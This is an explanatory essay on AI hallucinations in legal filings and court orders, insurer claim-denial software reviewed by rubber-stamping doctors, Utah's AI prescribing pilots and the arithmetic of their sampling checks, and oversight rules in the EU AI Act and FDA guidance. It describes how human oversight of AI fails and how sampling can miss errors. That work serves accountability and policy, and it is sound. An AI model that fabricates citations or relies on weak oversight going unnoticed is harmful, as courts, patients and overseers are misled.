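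A careless correction can make an error harder to catch. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants pointed out that a brief contained false quotations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the lawyers who had filed it admitted using AI and filed a corrected version the next day. They removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. A text search would have caught the false quotations, but finding the remaining errors required reading the cases.

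Some mistakes pass all of these checks, and it takes a lawyer who knows the case to catch them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points their client did not need to concede, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings.

### How many cases courts have found

Charlotin's database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had more than tripled in size by late November 2026. In October 2026, 1,492 of its 2,184 cases were American. The American share is high partly because court records are easier to get in the United States. In Britain, a barrister's separate count reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases the same month, according to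 Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives these figures for 2026:

| Quarter | Cases |
|---|---|
| January–March | 462 |
| April–June | 435 |
| July–September | 376 |
| October to late November | 117 |

The latest figures will probably rise, because Charlotin often finds decisions months after a court issues them. These four numbers add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held only 712 of those at the end of 2025, so he must have added about 230, a quarter of the 944, since then. If he finds late cases from 2026 at a similar rate, the decline will look smaller, but the last figure is low enough that some of the decline is probably real.

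Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. That explanation fits tools that search for cases before they answer, but Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT models answering without search invented more citations in late 2025 than in mid-2024. The errors may also be getting harder to notice. If filers are replacing invented cases with false descriptions of real ones, courts will catch fewer errors even if the total stays the same.

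Most of the people responsible are not lawyers. UNC Law Library counted 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June. About 60% involved people who represented themselves and 40% involved lawyers. Hicks puts the worldwide number involving lawyers at more than 800, roughly a third of the total. Unlike people who represent themselves, lawyers have the training and a professional duty to check what they file.

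The *AI Hallucination Cases* database undercounts the problem, partly by design. Charlotin writes that he generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, and discussed it in more than a passing reference. An accusation by the other side is not enough. The database leaves out filings that nobody checked, cases that settled before anyone noticed, and errors that a judge saw but did not write about.

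The count probably misses the most cases in state courts. About 720 of the 1,058 American cases were in federal courts, although people file the vast majority of lawsuits in state courts. Federal filings are all in one electronic system, while state records are scattered. Coverage varies even for published decisions. In early June, Lexis had attached warnings to 889 American decisions that discuss suspected AI inventions, and Westlaw to 797.

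Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". They may be a small share of all court filings, but nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text or how many of those contain errors. The database is better evidence of what happens when courts discover a false citation than of how often people file one.

### What lawyers must check, and what happens if they don't

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires lawyers in federal trial courts to check what they file. Anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that their legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata*, Castel reasoned that an invented opinion is not existing law. The rule applies again each time someone relies on the filing, so standing by a false citation is a further violation.

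When the other side asks for sanctions under the rule, the lawyer can avoid them by withdrawing the filing within 21 days. A judge in Castel's circuit who acts without such a request must find bad faith, which is more than carelessness, to impose sanctions. Castel said that poor research alone would not have met that standard, but Schwartz met it by keeping quiet after he failed to find *Varghese*.

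Lawyers also have duties under professional rules, which most states base on models written by the American Bar Association (ABA). Model Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise nonlawyers' work. The judges in *Farris* cited it because Howe had relied on staff to oversee CoCounsel's work, which he or another lawyer should have done. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies existing duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, but before filing anything in court, the lawyer must review the AI's citations and analysis and correct any errors. The judges in *Farris* added that lawyers need to know how a tool can go wrong even when it comes from a trusted publisher, and cited the tests by Magesh and colleagues.

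The penalties vary widely:

| Case | Errors | Lawyers' response | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Six invented opinions, among others | Stood by them for ten weeks | $5,000 shared with their firm |
| *Fletcher* | 16 false quotations, five other misstatements | Gave evasive answers | $2,500 |
| *Whiting* | More than two dozen fake citations and misstatements | Refused to explain | $15,000 each, the other side's legal fees and double costs |
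| *Farris* | Three false quotations, two misstated holdings | Admitted them when asked | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case |

The lawyer in *Fletcher* first told the court that she had relied on public versions of the cases. The judges checked the summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the false quotations. She did not admit using AI until they asked directly, and they wrote that an honest answer would probably have earned her a lighter penalty. Her brief was part of an appeal against sanctions on a colleague for failing to investigate a client's claims. The court had already cancelled those sanctions, so the appeal had merit without the invented support.

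In *Whiting*, the court ordered two Tennessee lawyers to explain how they had checked their citations. They replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it, and accused the court of harassment. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the judges never expressly found that AI had written the citations. They didn't need to, because in their view a lawyer must read and verify every citation, however it was produced.

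Citing invented cases can also contribute to a lawyer's suspension. On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (Court News Ohio, 2026) reports that she had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city. When a federal judge told her to produce them or explain why she couldn't, she filed 1,395 pages of other cases. She didn't admit that she couldn't find the four until the judge questioned her at a hearing. The federal court fined her $7,500. The suspension also covers other misconduct, including neglect of a roofing dispute that led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so it doesn't show what the penalty for four invented cases alone would be.

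In November, the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer whose AI-assisted submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes (So, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, 2026).

### Errors in judges' own orders

Two federal judges withdrew orders in 2025 after the parties pointed out errors AI had helped introduce. The judges explained what had happened in letters that the Administrative Office of the United States Courts passed to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked about the orders. In New Jersey, an intern of Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for research, and the order contained made-up quotations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025). In Mississippi, a law clerk of Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use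 by staff members*.

Both judges said the orders had skipped their offices' usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). As in *Farris*, a junior person used the tool and a senior one was responsible for the result. But the other side and the judge can catch a false citation in a lawyer's filing before anyone acts on it, whereas a judge's order can take effect at once. Wingate's order had paused a state law banning diversity programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

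The parties therefore became the only check, and the one that had just won had little reason to look for mistakes. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so the consequences were questions from Senator Grassley and bad publicity. Grassley also wanted the judges to put the original orders back on the public record. That would help people learn how the errors happened, but the copies would need a clear warning, as the history of *Varghese* shows.

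### Sanctions, disclosure, certification and automatic checks

Sanctions give lawyers a reason to check, but they have not stopped the problem. Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database came at least a year and a half after *Mata* made headlines. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court that he would not cite nonexistent cases again, then cited more in the next sentence. It also describes a laboratory experiment in which feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones made people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes, though people still accepted some.

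Lawyers who don't expect an error have little reason to fear a fine for it. Schwartz did not believe that ChatGPT could invent a case, and Howe said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel. Sanctions are probably better at getting lawyers to admit an error once someone finds it, provided that judges clearly reduce the penalty for those who do. Suspension and loss of pay also have no effect on people who represent themselves, although judges can order them to pay the other side's costs.

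A disclosure rule would require lawyers to say when they have used AI. This might help judges decide which filings to examine first, but it becomes less useful as more people use AI. Hicks cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work. If nearly every brief carries the same notice, judges can't use it to identify the ones with errors. The notice could also lead judges to distrust a carefully checked brief more than a careless one written without AI.

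The Fifth Circuit considered a rule that would have made lawyers and people representing themselves certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. It received 13 public comments, many of them objecting that existing rules already required accurate filings, and it dropped the proposal. Florida's Supreme Court adopted a verification requirement in May 2026. UNC Law Library reports that filers there must now verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

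In *Mata*, LoDuca swore that a filing was true without opening a single case, which is a good reason to doubt that another signature would help much. But a certificate that names each check might work better than a general promise. In another experiment described by Scientific American, researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT summarised academic sources badly and struggled with complex maths. The students checked its summaries more often but not its maths. Some blamed the time limit, and lawyers also work to deadlines. A specific warning can therefore change behaviour, but not reliably.

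Automatic checking works even when the lawyer doesn't suspect a problem. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, runs a free service that compares the citations in a document with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find. A court could run every filing through such a service on arrival. If the service also compared case names, it would have caught *Varghese* the day the filing arrived, and Avianca's lawyers would not have had to search for the case. Checking every filing would also treat everyone equally, including people without a lawyer, who could use the same free service before filing.

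Lawyers should be asked about a flagged citation rather than penalized for it, because free databases lack some genuine cases. The larger danger is that lawyers take a clean result as proof that the brief is sound. A lookup would have cleared every case cited in the *Farris* and *Fletcher* briefs. Software can also search for quotations, but Liu and colleagues' tests suggest that AI checkers still miss some misstated holdings and raise many false alarms.

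In *Whiting*, the judges ordered the lawyers to supply a copy of every case they had cited and to highlight the passages they had quoted. Courts issue such orders after they suspect a problem, but they could create a stronger check by requiring the same with every brief, at least for the cases that matter most to the argument. The lawyer would have to open each case and find the quoted passage, which is impossible if the quotation isn't there. The other side and the judge could then go straight to the highlighted text. This requirement would also have prevented Wilson's response in Ohio, because 1,395 pages are no use without the right passages marked.

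This would be hardest for people without a lawyer, who may struggle to get copies of the cases, so a court could accept links to a free database instead. Highlighting would also fail to catch outdated law, because the quoted words would still be in the overruled case. Catching it takes a citator, a tool that shows how later decisions have treated a case, and the established ones require paid subscriptions. The Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to label.

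## Laws that require a human decision: insurance reviews, prescribing pilots and the EU AI Act

Lawyers who sign a brief must check its citations, whatever software they used. Some laws go further and reserve a decision for a person, or require that a person be able to overrule the software. Courts and regulators must then determine how much the person has to do before the decision counts as theirs. American health insurers and their customers have litigated this question since 2023.

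### PxDx: denials signed in batches

Many American states require a health insurer to have a company doctor review a claim before denying it as not medically necessary. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had made this review almost instantaneous. Its PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system lists tests and treatments alongside the illnesses for which Cigna accepts them. Software flags claims that don't match the list, and a company doctor, called a medical director, signs the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

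Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is about 80 doctors working full time for both months.

Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it easier to pay for cheap tests. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Reviewing each file properly would probably have cost more than that. A rule that requires real review can therefore protect patients even if the doctors never disagree with the software, because it gives the insurer less reason to deny small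 claims.

Appeals correct few of the mistakes. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed after he received a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

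Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. In its reply to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna believes the lawsuits that followed the article are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

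In that lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients argue that their insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that medical directors did decide, using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. A California law that predates the lawsuit also allows only a licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

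A judge has to assume at this stage of a case that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had behaved this way. Cigna won several points. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not sue over PxDx because they had no evidence against a Cigna medical officer's statement that the system had not handled their claims. Drozd also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for the unpaid benefits themselves, because none of them had identified plan terms that covered their treatment.

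No court has yet ruled on what the doctors did. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August, many of them chosen with technology-assisted review. The two sides proposed March 2027 for finishing their written arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the trial date is 30 November 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

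### nH Predict: a prediction that staff allegedly had to follow

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. UnitedHealth's insurance arm is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private companies provide government-funded insurance to older Americans.

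In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and the families of deceased patients say that the company stopped paying for care when the predicted stay ran out. STAT, a health news outlet, had reported that managers told clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected number of days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. If that target applied to each patient, staff could depart from a 20-day prediction by less than five hours. The complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who did not follow the model, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. If this is true, even staff who read every file carefully could have been unable to act on what they found.

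UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing in which each side summarised its case, the company said the evidence would show that physician medical directors, not AI, made the decisions to deny coverage.

The law firm AGG quotes the plaintiffs' allegation, often repeated in coverage of the case, that the model has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. At those rates, out of 100,000 denials, 200 patients would have appealed and 180 would have won, and nobody would have rechecked the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials is probably well below 90%, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

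A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and its software, nH Predict, in 2019. UnitedHealth started using both at once, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims. The remaining two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires the company to hand over documents about its internal AI review board and about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the medical directors and care coordinators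 who made recommendations about patients' care. These records may be the most useful, because they could show what happened to employees who disagreed with a prediction. The company does not have to disclose the source code.

UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all the allegations in its September filing, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), and notes that no court has certified a class. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a schedule under which the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Elkins has since given the plaintiffs another month to name their experts, so later dates may also move (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

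### What California now demands of the reviewer

Both lawsuits depend heavily on what the insurers promised their customers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, puts a similar promise into law and adds rules for the software. An AI system, algorithm or other software tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do that, and they must review and consider:

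- the recommendation of the provider who asked for the care
- the patient's medical history
- the patient's individual circumstances

The law covers simple software as well as AI, so an insurer could not avoid it by showing that a tool like PxDx is only a list. The software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, which the *Lokken* plaintiffs allege nH Predict does. Insurers must also periodically review the tool's performance and let the state inspect the tool.

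Software may still approve care without a doctor, and a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. The human check applies to denials, where a mistake would hurt the patient.

No reviewer could read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so batch signing would plainly break this law. A reviewer who opens each file for two minutes and always agrees with the software would be harder to judge. The statute sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to report how often their reviewers disagree with the tool. Even that rate would be ambiguous, because a reviewer who never disagrees may have an excellent tool or may not be paying attention. The state could find out which by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials, including ones nobody appealed.

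SB 1120 also leaves out many patients. Large employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Federal law also exempts Medicare Advantage plans, so a Californian whose nursing care ended because of nH Predict would have to rely on federal rules, which require decisions based on the individual patient's circumstances. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but could not end care based on the prediction alone.

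### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing the opposite approach by temporarily lifting a requirement for a human decision and monitoring the results. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to adjust how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period. The office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It stresses in *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* that an agreement does not mean the state endorses the technology.

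The first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and lets AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician verifies the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% of later prescriptions, chosen at random, get a safety review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) runs for 12 months.

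On 20 April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter strongly recommending that the Doctronic pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Less than six months later, the state went further with a second company.

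That pilot, with Nolla Health, started on 5 October and lets AI issue new prescriptions for acne. The AI both diagnoses the patient and chooses the drug, which a clinician has already done in the case of a renewal, but it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

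The physician is in the loop only in the first stage. In the second, a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician notices the error. In the third, no physician sees most of the prescriptions. The safety of the third stage therefore depends on what the first two could have revealed and on how many prescriptions are sampled each week.

### How many prescriptions a physician would have to check

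Suppose the AI makes a mistake in 1% of prescriptions, for example by giving a retinoid cream to a pregnant patient, which doctors generally avoid. If a physician checks *n* prescriptions chosen at random and recognises every mistake, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

Physicians don't recognise every mistake, and those who edited AI-drafted discharge papers missed nearly half. If the reviewer notices only half, the 0.99 becomes 0.995:

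| Prescriptions checked | Chance of finding an error if the reviewer notices all of them | If the reviewer notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% |

If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, a reviewer who catches every mistake would still have a 37% chance of finding none in the first 100. A clean record at that point is compatible with an error rate as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, that limit falls to about 0.6%, but a serious mistake that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions would have had only a 39% chance of appearing.

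The weekly sample matters most if the AI gets worse later, perhaps after a software update. If the AI began making a new error in 1% of prescriptions, a physician who caught every error in the sample would need 30 weeks at ten prescriptions a week, or six weeks at 50, to have a 95% chance of finding one. Finding one error would not establish the rate, since one mistake in 100 prescriptions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 0.1% to more than 5%. The physician would need to check many more prescriptions before deciding whether to stop the pilot.

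Doctronic's rule of sampling a fixed share has a different weakness. If physicians review 10% of prescriptions, they will see on average one in ten of the errors, however common errors are, and the rest will reach patients unreviewed. This may be acceptable for a mild cream, but for a drug that can cause serious harm, the state could require a larger sample or keep the physician's approval in place.

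### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act takes a broader approach and applies the same oversight rule to many kinds of "high-risk" AI. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
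- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because an employee who understands the software may still be unable to overrule it if managers punish departures from its predictions, as the plaintiffs allege happened at UnitedHealth.

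For most systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each output. A Spanish hospital that left low-risk mammograms unread might argue that its radiologists oversee the software by tracking its scores, auditing samples and switching it off when something looks wrong. Regulators might disagree, since nobody could reverse the result for a particular woman without looking at her scan. The duty to remain aware of automation bias also offers limited protection, because training does not seem to remove the bias.

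A separate EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Like Drozd in his ruling on Cigna, the court did not treat a decision as human just because a person took the last step.

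Article 14 applies to medicine mainly through the EU's rules on medical devices. Software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, including programs that score mammograms. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

For the courts, the list covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It leaves out purely administrative support, such as removing names from judgments. OLGA, the Stuttgart court's tool for diesel claims, extracts facts and suggests case groups, so it probably falls within the list. Its maker could still argue for an exemption that covers narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The legal research tools that law firms use are not on the list, because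 they don't assist judges.

None of these oversight duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as judicial AI and in August 2027 for medical devices. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would not apply directly. It reasoned that manufacturers already face detailed device rules. However, those rules contain much less about how a doctor should oversee AI.

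### When an opportunity to check replaces testing

In the United States, software that helps doctors make decisions can be exempt from the FDA's rules for medical devices if doctors can check its recommendations. Congress set the conditions in 2016, and the FDA explains them in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

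To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which information the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it did in testing. The software should also flag missing patient information. Tools for urgent decisions are unlikely to qualify, because a doctor has no time to review the basis for their recommendations. The 2026 version is more permissive than the previous one in some respects. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules merely because software recommends a single option, if only that option is clinically appropriate.

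Mammography software fails the first condition, so it remains a device no matter how it explains its results. Nolla's AI would not fit the exemption once it prescribes without a physician, because it would no longer be advising a professional. A tool that answers a doctor's question and cites guidelines comes much closer to fitting the exemption.

CORA, the dermatology tool, fits that description, but the physicians who tested it often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The FDA's condition is that the software be intended to let a doctor review the basis for its recommendations, so a product can avoid FDA review even if nobody has measured how often doctors who do that catch its mistakes.

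### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, objects to this kind of reasoning. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they mostly rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do badly. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice and often cannot tell the difference. Green argues that the policies also cause harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error, although they chose the software and the employee had little chance of correcting it.

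Much of the evidence from medicine and law supports the first half of this argument. A triage nurse cannot see from one recommendation that a model treats women differently. The lawyers who reviewed an opioid manufacturer's documents passed their own quality check even though they had rejected many documents that an expert considered relevant. In both cases, the organisation was better placed than the individual to find the problem.

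The insurance cases fit the second half of Green's argument less well. Cigna's medical directors signed the denials, but the patients sued Cigna. The requirement for a human decision let them argue that the company had broken its promise, without first having to prove that PxDx was inaccurate. Without that promise or California's law, Cigna could have defended batch denials as an efficient way to apply its coverage policy. The best reply to Green is that requiring a person to decide can oblige the company to give that person the time, information and freedom to do it, and a court can hold the company responsible if it doesn't.

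The reply works only if outsiders can find out what the reviewers did. Patients learned about PxDx because someone leaked internal documents, and the *Lokken* plaintiffs needed a court order to get UnitedHealth's staff records. Even if patients win in court, a company could give its doctors more time without making them better at spotting errors.

Green still wants people involved in these decisions, but he proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as the policy assumes. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency goes ahead. Applied strictly, this could block tools whose oversight nobody has yet had a chance to test, including some that would help patients.

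A pilot could produce the missing evidence if it tested the reviewer as well as the AI. While a physician still approves every prescription, Utah could insert fictional cases containing known mistakes among the real ones. If the physician caught only 10 of 20 mistakes, the right-hand column of the table would be the realistic one. The state could then enlarge the later samples, or keep the approval stage until the reviews improved.
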